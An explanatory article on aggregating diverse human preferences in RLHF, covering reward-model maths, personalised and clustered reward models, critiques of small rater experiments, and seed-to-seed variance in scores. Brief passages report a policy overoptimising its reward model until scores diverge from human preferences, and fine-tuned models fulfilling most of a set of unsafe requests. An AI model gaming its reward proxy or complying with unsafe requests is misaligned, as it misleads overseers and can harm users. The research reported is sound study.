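# Aggregating Diverse Human Preferences in RLHF and Testing Whether It Helps

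## How human comparisons train a reward model, and what happens when people disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on people's judgements of its responses. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict those picks, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue that RLHF remains necessary for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which no program can check.

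Developers usually pool everyone's choices into one dataset and train a single reward model on it. This is sensible if people mostly agree and their remaining disagreements come from inattention. But people also differ in lasting ways over length, politics, religion or how blunt a chatbot should be. These stable differences are called preference heterogeneity. Since 2023, researchers have proposed reward models for groups or individuals, and explicit rules for combining people's rewards. Experiments have to test whether any of these beats the pooled model, which is harder than it looks because scores also change when the same method is trained twice.

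### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it (train it further) on example responses that people have written. Writing good examples is slow, and for many qualities there is no single right response. Comparing two candidate responses is much easier, so in the next stage people compare responses instead of writing them.

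Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran an early version of the whole pipeline at OpenAI to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries of the same post. To make the reward model, the team took their fine-tuned language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result to predict the labellers' choices. They then trained the language model itself (the "policy") to write summaries that get higher numbers, using proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Labellers preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary to the one by the post's author 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was fine-tuned only on human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

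The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects choices to numbers. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The probability that someone prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller passed over, the loss for that comparison is

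$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training minimises its average. A gap of 3 in the right direction costs 0.05, while the same gap in the wrong direction costs 3.05. Rewards have no natural zero here. Add ten to the reward of every response to a prompt and all the probabilities stay as they were, so only the gaps mean anything.

A reward model can be divided into two parts, which later methods treat separately. Most of the network turns the prompt and response into a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$, called the representation. The last layer multiplies those features by weights $w$ and sums the results to get the reward $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$. Liu and colleagues point out that when the representation is fixed, fitting $w$ is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the feature vector has 4,096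 entries.

Policy training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy tends to produce responses unlike anything the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. Stiennon and colleagues saw this as they optimised harder. Summaries got better, then worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

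Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best policy, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and the extra term cancels as soon as one takes the gap between two responses. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

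$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss over the policy's own probabilities, so the policy also serves as a reward model. This removes a training stage and the repeated sampling that reinforcement learning requires. But DPO still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption and normally uses pooled data, so disagreement between people causes much the same problems.

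Researchers usually grade a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons held out from training in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. We can't expect a pooled model to reach 100%, because no single scoring can match two people who choose differently on the same pair, and the labellers in the Reddit project agreed with each other only 72% of the time. Pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart the two scores are. Liu and colleagues warn that high accuracy does not guarantee a good policy, since training pushes the policy towards responses that the held-out comparisons may not cover.

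### Two populations that look the same

Two hypothetical populations of 100 people compare the same two responses, A and B, to one prompt. In the first, 70 people always prefer A and 30 always prefer B. In the second, each person picks A 70% of the time.

In a large sample of anonymous picks from either population, 70% favour A. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when $\sigma$ of the reward gap equals 0.7, which means a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The fitted model is therefore the same for both populations. It scores A above B and gets 70% of held-out picks right.

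Now suppose the model also receives the identity of the person asking. In the first population, it can learn which 30 people prefer B and score B higher for them, so its accuracy can reach 100%. In the second population, identity doesn't improve accuracy, because the best prediction for every person is still A, which is wrong 30% of the time.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) expresses the pooled preference as the average, over people, of each person's probability of choosing a response. Anonymous data contain only this average, which many different sets of individual probabilities can produce. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if two populations have the same average, any test to tell them apart using only anonymous forced choices must be wrong at least half the time on one of them, however much data it gets.

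In both populations, two different people disagree with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$. Asking the same person twice tells the populations apart, because people in the first never contradict themselves, while people in the second do so 42% of the time.

| | 70 always pick A, 30 always pick B | Everyone picks A 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward gap | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of the pooled model | 70% | 70% |
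| Best accuracy of personal models | 100% | 70% |
| Two different people disagree | 42% | 42% |
| One person, asked twice, gives two answers | 0% | 42% |

The difference between the last two rows measures how much of the disagreement persists. Saravanan and colleagues show that if A counts as +1 and B as −1, this difference equals half the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. That variance is 0.84 in the first population and zero in the second.

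Suppose 40 people always prefer A and the other 60 don't care but have to choose, so they flip a coin. Again 70% of picks go to A. Asked twice, people contradict themselves 30% of the time, which is less than the 42% expected if everyone had the same 70% chance of picking A, so some stable difference exists. Yet a personal model predicts the 40 correctly every time and the 60 half the time, so it is right 70% of the time, no better than always predicting A. Stability within a person is necessary for personalising to improve predictions, but it isn't sufficient. Some people must also reliably prefer the option that the majority doesn't. Letting people answer "no preference" would identify those who are flipping coins, and Saravanan and colleagues recommend collecting such answers alongside the repeated questions.

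Researchers therefore need repeated labels with user identifiers to tell whether personalising can help. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the possible gain the "room for personalization", which is bounded below by the pooled model's accuracy and above by people's consistency. In the example, it is 30 points for the first population and zero for the second. Real raters fall between the two, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varies continuously across its raters.

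The type of task helps predict whether disagreement between raters is error or a real difference of opinion. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a scale of tasks. Counting the words in a document is at one end, where disagreement means someone made a mistake. Deciding whether a text is sexist is at the other, where raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and disagreement is worth keeping. Kraus and Kroll caution that some of the disagreement on subjective tasks will still be error.

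### The data that make a test possible

Few datasets record the same person answering the same question twice. Instead, researchers usually take many comparisons by one identified person on different prompts and check whether some of that person's choices predict the others. This requires slightly more than stable preferences, since the person's tastes must also carry over from prompt to prompt. Three sources of such data recur in the experiments.

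Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 judgements from their summarisation project as the Reddit TL;DR comparisons ("too long; didn't read", internet shorthand for a summary). The dataset includes labeller identifiers, but most pairs have only one judgement.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. Participants rated responses from 1 to 100, and each rating is linked to the participant's pseudonymous identifier and survey profile.

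*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

Identifiers don't help if the two candidate responses barely differ on the thing people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained a response leaning towards traditional values. In the other sets, someone who wanted such a response could not choose one. When the team instead asked a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%, and they built the Community Alignment dataset from sets of that kind. If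 an older dataset shows little disagreement, this may be partly because its candidate responses were too similar.

### What one model makes of mixed preferences

The pooled model recovers the right average when there are only two responses to compare, but it may not when there are three or more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of people who each follow a Bradley–Terry model does not in general follow one itself. For example, suppose half the people prefer A to B by a reward gap of 3 and B to C by another 3, while the other half are indifferent among all three. Pooled, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. Because reward gaps add up, a single set of rewards that matches both figures must predict that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 75%.

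So the fit has to compromise. Shirali and colleagues show that, with plenty of data, DPO's implied reward ranks responses by how often a random person prefers each one to a random alternative from the dataset, a quantity known in voting theory as the Borda count. How strongly people feel has little effect on this ranking. In one of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium. Long and short tie for the highest average reward, but the pooled ranking puts medium narrowly first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either. The ranking also depends on which alternatives were sampled. In another example, raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

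Averaging people's rewards would avoid both problems, but nobody can compute that average from anonymous choices. Shirali and colleagues show that even a little identity information helps, such as knowing that the same person labelled two comparisons. Response times may partly substitute for this information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together are enough to estimate the population's average preference, provided people decide as a standard psychological model describes and are all equally cautious.

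### Four ways to handle disagreement

The most direct way to handle disagreement is to train one reward model per person. This does not assume that people resemble each other, and with enough data from each person, no other approach should do better. But the median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, while the last layer of a reward model can have 4,096 weights. A model fitted to so little data will depend heavily on which 19 comparisons the person happened to see, a kind of error statisticians call variance. A pooled model, trained on everyone's comparisons, has plenty of data but learns the wrong preferences for anyone who differs from the group. More data of the same kind will not correct this error, which is called bias.

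Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the training data, over a range from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. If that rate holds for single labellers, splitting such a dataset evenly among five people would lower each model's accuracy by roughly two and a half points, before any gain from personalising. Where the labellers mostly agree, that gain could easily be too small to make up for the loss.

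The other approaches are meant to need less data from each person. Clustered reward models sort people into a few groups with similar preferences and train one model for each group, so each model is trained on more data but ignores differences within its group. A finer-grained approach uses one representation $\phi$ for everybody and gives each person $u$ a small vector of user weights $w_u$, so that $r_u(x,y) = w_u^\top \phi(x,y)$. Everyone's comparisons help train the representation, which needs the most data, and the few comparisons from one person are needed only to fit that person's weights. This works to the extent that people care about the same features in different proportions. If someone's preferences depend on a feature missing from the shared representation, no choice of weights will recover it.

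All of these approaches produce several reward models, but a developer may want, or be able to run, only one chatbot. The remaining approach estimates different people's rewards and combines them with an aggregation rule, such as taking the average or protecting whoever fares worst. Because it aims for a defensible compromise, accuracy for each individual is no longer the obvious way to judge it.

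## Personal and group reward models for five summary raters

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, compared a pooled reward model with personalised and clustered ones, using the choices of five people who had rated Reddit summaries. Most of the paper is theory. It gives a procedure for fitting each kind of model and proves how fast the errors shrink as the data grow. The experiment is small, but it tests all three kinds of model on the same raters, and other researchers have since reused its design. (The paper also proposes aggregation rules for developers who want a single model, which is a separate problem.)

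### Shared features and personal weights

In the personalised model, the shared representation has two stages. A pre-trained language model turns a prompt and response into $d$ numbers, and a trainable function with parameters $\omega$ turns these into $k$ features. As before, person $u$'s reward is the inner product of the features and the user weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u^\top \phi_\omega(x,y).$$

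Suppose raters see the same two features in each summary, coverage and brevity, but weight them differently. Summary A scores 3 on coverage and 1 on brevity, while summary B scores 1 and 2. A rater with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A a reward of 3.5 and B a reward of 2, so under the Bradley–Terry model this rater picks A 82% of the time. Another rater, with weights of 0.2 and 1, gives A a reward of 1.6 and B a reward of 2.2, and picks B 65% of the time.

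Nobody knows the features or the weights in advance, so the method fits both at once. If $N$ people each supply $N_p$ comparisons, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected responses, the method solves

$$\max_{\omega,\,w_1,\dots,w_N}\ \sum_{u=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\log\sigma\Big(w_u^\top\big[\phi_\omega(x_{uj},y_{uj}^+)-\phi_\omega(x_{uj},y_{uj}^-)\big]\Big),$$

with a limit on the length of each $w_u$. This is the same maximum-likelihood objective as for a pooled model, except that each comparison uses the weights of the person who made it. One rater's comparison therefore changes the shared parameters and that rater's own weights, and leaves everybody else's weights alone.

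The solution isn't unique, because rotating the feature vectors and all the weight vectors in the same way leaves every reward unchanged. A single fitted feature therefore may not correspond to a recognizable quality such as brevity. The proofs assume that the solution is unique except for rotations and reflections.

When a new person arrives, the method freezes the representation and fits only that person's $k$ weights to their comparisons, by logistic regression.

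The full method then trains a policy for each person. Many reward functions fit the data almost as well as the best one, so the method scores each policy, relative to a reference, under the least favourable of these functions and looks for the policy with the highest score. This caution discourages responses that the comparisons provide little information about. The theorems describe this cautious version, but Park and colleagues left the caution out of their experiments for computational reasons.

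### How the error depends on users and comparisons

Let $J_u(\pi)$ be the average true reward that person $u$ gets from policy $\pi$. Let $\pi_u^*$ be the best policy for that person and $\hat\pi_u$ the one the method produces. Leaving out constants and a small regularisation term, Park and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_u(\pi_u^*)-J_u(\hat\pi_u)\ \lesssim\ C_u\sqrt{\frac{k\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N\,N_p}+\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{N_p}}.$$

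$C_u$ is small when the comparisons in the data cover the kind of response the best policy would produce. The quantity $\log\mathcal N$ measures how many meaningfully different sets of reward functions the method can choose from, and it grows roughly with the number of parameters.

The fraction with $N N_p$ in the denominator is the error from learning the representation, which everyone's comparisons help reduce. The other fraction is the error from learning person $u$'s $k$ weights. Only that person's $N_p$ comparisons reduce it, however many other people join. Because of the square root, halving this part of the error takes four times as many comparisons from the same person.

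Park and colleagues also prove that every method has a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{k/N_p}$. Keeping $k$ small reduces this error for someone with few comparisons.

The number of parameters saved by sharing depends heavily on the number of users. With a linear map from $d$ numbers to $k$ features, the shared model has about $dk+Nk$ parameters, while separate reward models on the original numbers have $Nd$. If $d$ is 4,096 and $k$ is 10, the counts are as follows.

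| | 5 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each user | 20,480 | 4,096,000 |
| Ten shared features | 41,010 | 50,960 |

Sharing cuts the number of parameters by a factor of 80 with 1,000 users but doubles it with five. With five users, this kind of sharing saves parameters only if four or fewer features are enough.

The functional form of the bounds is useful, but their numerical values are too large to be informative. If the largest possible reward gap is 3, the theorem's definitions multiply the representation term by more than 200,000, so nobody could use the bound to decide whether 5,000 comparisons from each rater are enough.

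The proofs also assume that a common representation exists. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its method learns a compact adjustment to the network for each person, with one component shared by all the adjustments. The error depends on the amount of data in a similar way, but part of it remains however many comparisons each person supplies. That part reflects the differences between people that the shared component cannot express, and it disappears if a common representation exists.

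### Why the weights have to be diverse

Dividing the amount of data needed to learn the representation by $N$ is only justified if different raters provide information about different features. Suppose the true features are coverage and brevity, and every rater weights them two to one. Their choices depend only on twice the coverage plus the brevity, so the two features cannot be separated using this data. The fitted model may predict all of these raters' choices well but still predict poorly for a new rater who cares only about brevity.

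Park and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about the matrix $W=[w_1,\dots,w_N]$ of everyone's true weights. They require its $k$-th largest squared singular value to be at least of order $N/k$. In other words, for every direction $v$ of length 1 in the feature space,

$$\sum_{u=1}^{N}(v^\top w_u)^2 \ \ge\ c\,\frac{N}{k}$$

for some constant $c$. No direction may receive much less than an even share of the users' attention.

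Disagreement alone does not satisfy this condition. If half the raters have weights $w$ and the other half have $-w$, the two halves disagree about everything, but all the weights lie along a single line.

Without the assumption, Park and colleagues prove a weaker result. The average error across users still shrinks as more people join, but the guarantee for any particular user does not improve. This makes sense, since a person who cares about something nobody else does gets little help from the others' data and hardly affects the average.

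Some experiments find a benefit from personalising and others find none, so Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when it should work in principle. Kang measures regret, the reward lost by recommending the response that the current model ranks first instead of the one the user would like best. Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the system runs. A simple learner achieves this by refitting to all its data after every choice. Without enough diversity, total regret after $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as $\log T$ in the worst case, for every learner in a broad class.

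So diversity is necessary as well as sufficient for the fastest learning. Kang's condition requires users' weights to cover only the directions in which an error could change the top-ranked response, whereas Park and colleagues require coverage of all $k$. Weights that span every direction meet Kang's condition, and it is much easier to check whether they do so. For data collected in advance, under the same condition, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

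These results assume that each user's favourite response beats the runner-up by some minimum margin, which is a strong assumption for summaries because two candidates are often about equally good. Beyond the proofs, Kang's evidence comes from simulated users. In the online test, ten users with ten features made choices over 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 per user, and the population met the diversity condition. Mistakes were common early on and rare afterwards.

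Five real raters are a poor fit for this theory. Their weights can span at most five directions, so Park and colleagues' assumption can hold only if $k$ is five or less. The language models in Park and colleagues' experiment produce 4,096 features.

### Sorting raters into groups

Training and running a separate language model for each person may be impractical, so Park and colleagues also propose putting people into $K$ groups. Each group has one set of weights $w_{(c)}$, and each person belongs to the group whose weights make their choices most probable:

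$$\max_{w_{(1)},\dots,w_{(K)}}\ \sum_{u=1}^{N}\ \max_{c\le K}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\log P_{w_{(c)}}\big(\text{choice } j \text{ by person } u\big).$$

With $K=1$ everyone shares one set of weights, as in a pooled model, and with $K=N$ there can be one set for each person. In between, the problem is circular. The best weights depend on who is in each group, and the best groups depend on the weights. Park and colleagues deal with this by alternating between the two. Their practical version uses DPO, so each group gets its own policy instead of a separate reward model:

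1. Pick $K$ people at random and train one starting model on each person's comparisons. Put everyone else in a random group.
2. Pick $K$ people at random again. Calculate how probable each person's choices are under every group's current model, and move the person to the group with the highest probability.
3. Update each group's model with a few training steps on the comparisons of the people just assigned to it.
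4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then assign everybody one last time.

Step 2 assigns each rater to the group whose model gives the highest probability to all their choices together, which isn't always the model with the highest pairwise accuracy. Suppose a rater has made three choices. Group 1's model gave them probabilities of 90%, 90% and 10%, so it predicted two correctly. Group 2's model gave them 60%, 45% and 45%, so it predicted one correctly. The probability of all three choices together is 8% under the first model and 12% under the second, so the rater joins group 2. One confident mistake can outweigh two correct predictions. With thousands of comparisons per rater, a single mistake matters little, but if a model is often confidently wrong about a rater's choices, the rater will be assigned to another group.

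Alternating schemes like this can settle on a poor grouping, depending on the random start. Five raters can be split into two groups in only 15 ways, so every split could be tried. Park and colleagues don't report which raters were grouped together or whether repeated runs produced the same groups.

The error bound for clustering contains both sides of the trade-off. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the average loss per person is at most of order

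$$\left(\frac{\log(K/\delta)+kK\log(N_p/k)}{N_p}+\frac{k\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N\,N_p}+D^2\right)^{1/4}.$$

$D$ measures how much people differ from the rest of their group. For each person, take the largest difference any reward function could have between its fit to that person's choices and its fit to the group's choices. $D$ is the average of these differences over people. Adding groups makes $D$ smaller, and so lowers the bias, because people can join others who are more like them. But adding groups also raises the variance, because it increases $kK$, the number of group weights to estimate.

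Because of the fourth root, halving the variance part of this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for personal models. Park and colleagues explain that the proof has to hold for any grouping the algorithm might produce. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect groups to predict choices better than personal models do. The advantage of groups is that a developer has only $K$ models to train and run.

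### The five-rater experiment

Park and colleagues kept the five raters who had made the most training comparisons in the Reddit TL;DR data. They sampled each rater's data down to the size of the smallest set. This left 5,373 training comparisons and 1,238 validation comparisons per rater, or 26,865 and 6,190 in total.

They built reward models from two language models, GPT-J 6B and Meta's LLaMA3 8B, both already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. For the general representation, they froze the first 70% of the layers and trained the rest together with the raters' weights. For the linear representation, they froze the whole language model and trained only the final layer. The clustered models used two groups.

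| Reward model | Sets of weights | Language model layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ("naive RLHF") | 1 | Not stated |
| Personalised, general | 5 | Last 30% |
| Personalised, linear | 5 | None |
| Clustered, general | 2 | Last 30% |

In their survey, Liu and colleagues ask whether RLHF should aim for an average utility, a separate utility for each subgroup, a personalised utility or a robust aggregate. This experiment aims for personalised utility, since it measures pairwise accuracy on each rater's own choices.

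Park and colleagues trained each method three times and plotted the accuracies in a figure, but they give no accuracy numbers in the text. They report that the general representation beat the linear one for personalised models and that clustering worked well. For LLaMA3 8B, the personalised and clustered models with a general representation each differed from the pooled model in a t-test (p < 0.006). Chance variation between runs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test does not show the size of the gap or its cause. Park and colleagues claim no such difference for GPT-J 6B in the text.

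Liu, Wang and colleagues also used the five most active raters and the same two language models, and they report their scores, which give some idea of how large the differences are. On LLaMA3 8B, their method scored 74.65%, against 73.25% for the existing methods they compared it with. On GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. Their method raised the score by about one percentage point, and using LLaMA3 8B instead of GPT-J 6B raised it by more than seven.

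A better pooled model might therefore gain as much as a personal one. Labellers in the original project agreed with each other 72% of the time. If that figure holds for these five, the best possible accuracy of a pooled model is between 72% (if the raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others) and 83% (if the majority were equally large on every pair). Scores of 73% to 75% may leave plenty of room for improvement without personalising.

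### What else could explain the gap

The general version trains roughly two billion parameters in the last 30% of LLaMA3 8B's layers, while the linear version trains only about 20,000, in five sets of weights on 4,096 features. The general version may be more accurate because it can learn more about what makes a good summary, which would help a pooled model just as much. Training a pooled model with a frozen language model would test this. If freezing the language model lowered the pooled model's accuracy by the same amount, the gap would not be due to personalising.

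The training settings may also have left the linear version undertrained. Park and colleagues report one learning rate for their reward models, one millionth, and a single pass through the data in batches of eight, which makes about 3,360 steps. A rate that low is common when adjusting a whole network, but a final layer trained alone usually needs a much higher one.

The comparison with the pooled model has a similar weakness, because the paper doesn't report how many of that model's layers were trainable. If all of them were, compared with 30% in the other models, freezing layers could account for part of the difference. The natural control is a pooled model with the same 70% of layers frozen, trained on the same data, with one set of weights instead of the personalised model's five.

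Personal weights may also reflect differences between the summaries that the raters saw. Most pairs in the dataset have only one judgement, so the five raters mostly judged different pairs. If one rater happened to get many pairs in which the longer summary was also better, that rater's weights could reward length. This would improve predictions on validation pairs of the same kind, even if the rater had the same tastes as everyone else. Having all five judge the same pairs would remove this possibility.

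My biggest reservation would apply even if all these controls came out well.

Sharing a representation should help most when each person has supplied very little data, which is the situation the method is meant for, but the experiment used the five raters with the most data. Each contributed more than 280 times as many training comparisons as the median PRISM participant made in total. The experiment also has no separately trained model for each rater, so it can't show whether sharing a representation works better than not sharing one. And because all five raters took part in training, the step for adding a new user is untested.

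### A follow-up with 21 raters

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried grouping raters using more people from the same dataset. They found 40 raters who appear in both its training and test portions, and built reward models for 21 of them. Using GPT-Neo-1.3B, a much smaller language model, they learned a reward model together with a vector of 16 numbers for each rater. They then split the raters into two groups by these vectors and trained one reward model per group, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

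The pooled model's pairwise accuracy, which the paper calls "win-rate", was 52.1%. The two group models scored 53.2% and 52.7%. If the two groups' test comparisons together make up the pooled model's test set, grouping raised overall accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

These figures appear to come from one run of each model, and the paper gives no error bars. All three are barely better than guessing, and far below the roughly 66% that GPT-J 6B reached with the five most active raters. Models that predict people's preferences this poorly are unlikely to have learned much about how those preferences differ.

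The groups may be arbitrary. Shashidhar and colleagues represented each of 21 raters as a vector of 16 numbers and compared raters by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The highest similarity they list is 0.45. If the vectors pointed in random directions, about seven of the 210 pairs would be at least that similar. When they used vectors of eight numbers instead, they listed different pairs as most alike. Training two more models on randomly chosen groups of the same sizes would show whether sorting the raters by similarity contributed anything.

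## How much scores change when the same training is repeated

Shashidhar and colleagues' group models scored up to about a point higher than their pooled model. If they had trained the pooled model again on the same data, its score would have changed too. A one-point gain is convincing if repeated runs usually agree to within a tenth of a point, but not if they often differ by two points.

Training involves random choices, which the computer generates from a starting number called the seed. To repeat a method, researchers retrain with a new seed and keep everything else the same. They usually describe the spread of the resulting scores by its standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical run's score is from the average. A reported score could also have come out differently for reasons other than the seed.

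### Sources of variation

The seed typically sets the initial values of newly added weights and the order of the training examples. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, it sets both, while the pretrained network stays the same in every run. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the policy learns from responses it samples during training.

A score also depends on the test data. Redrawing the split between training and test comparisons changes both the data the model learns from and the data it is scored on. The score also contains chance error because every test set is finite. If a reward model would get 74% right over an unlimited supply of comparisons, its score on the 6,190 validation comparisons in Park and colleagues' experiment would have a standard error (the expected size of the chance error) of about 0.6 percentage points. On one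 rater's 1,238 comparisons, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so the same chatbot can get a different grade when researchers test it again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Contextual Candour* (2026) notes that when another language model does the grading, its verdicts can vary a little even at temperature zero. A reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, so pairwise accuracy mostly avoids this problem.

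In personalisation experiments, the raters are a sample too. If personal models raise accuracy by 3 points for half of all people and lower it by 1 point for the other half, the average gain is 1 point, but an estimate from five randomly recruited people has a standard error of 0.9 points. Retraining on the same five people's data cannot measure this sampling error.

| Source | What could have been different | When only the training seed changes |
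|---|---|---|
| Seed | Initial weights, order of examples, responses sampled in training | Varies |
| Train/test split | Which comparisons the model learns from | Fixed, unless the seed also sets the split |
| Finite test set | Which prompts and responses are in the test | Fixed |
| Output sampling | The wording of a chatbot's answers | Varies, unless the temperature is zero |
| Recruitment | Which people rated the responses | Fixed |

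*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "prediction noise", which a team can observe by repeating a run, from "data noise", which shows up only when the test questions change. Results over several seeds don't always come from repeated training. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results over five seeds, but these control how the trained models sample their answers.

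### How large the seed's effect is

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. The standard deviation of accuracy was 18.22 percentage points on SuperGLUE's version of RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, and 0.07 on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. They call these figures variances, but their formula takes a square root.

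The average accuracy on RTE was 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18 points, which seems too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Most likely, some runs failed to learn anything. For example, three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would produce both figures, and guessing gets about half the answers right on this task.

Runs with similar total scores can also give different answers to individual questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

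Much larger models can also have bad runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. In the bad run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe the team had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

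The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points, but three runs are far too few to estimate it precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) found that scores varied much less between runs when reinforcement learning was used to train models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation below 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. Each score averaged ten attempts per problem, which removes much of the variation from output sampling. But in one 32-billion-parameter setting, the share of incorrect programs on hard problems had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

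Scores on parts of a test can vary more between runs than the overall score does. *CaveBench* (2026) reports two runs that used KTO, a preference-training method. They scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions. A personalised model's accuracy for each rater could vary in the same way while its average hardly changes, so anyone claiming that a method helps a particular rater would need to check how much that rater's results vary between runs.

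Safety scores vary too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on harmless instructions with five different seeds and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled. After four passes through the data, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Only the seed differed between training runs, but the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some of this range comes from output sampling. The score of one unchanged model also varied across five tests at that temperature.

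Smaller test sets make the seed's effect look larger. *SD-Search* (2026) trained each method with five seeds. The standard deviations were 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets of more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a set of 125. Every run was tested on the same questions, but by chance the runs differed on a few of them, and with only 125 questions these differences don't average out.

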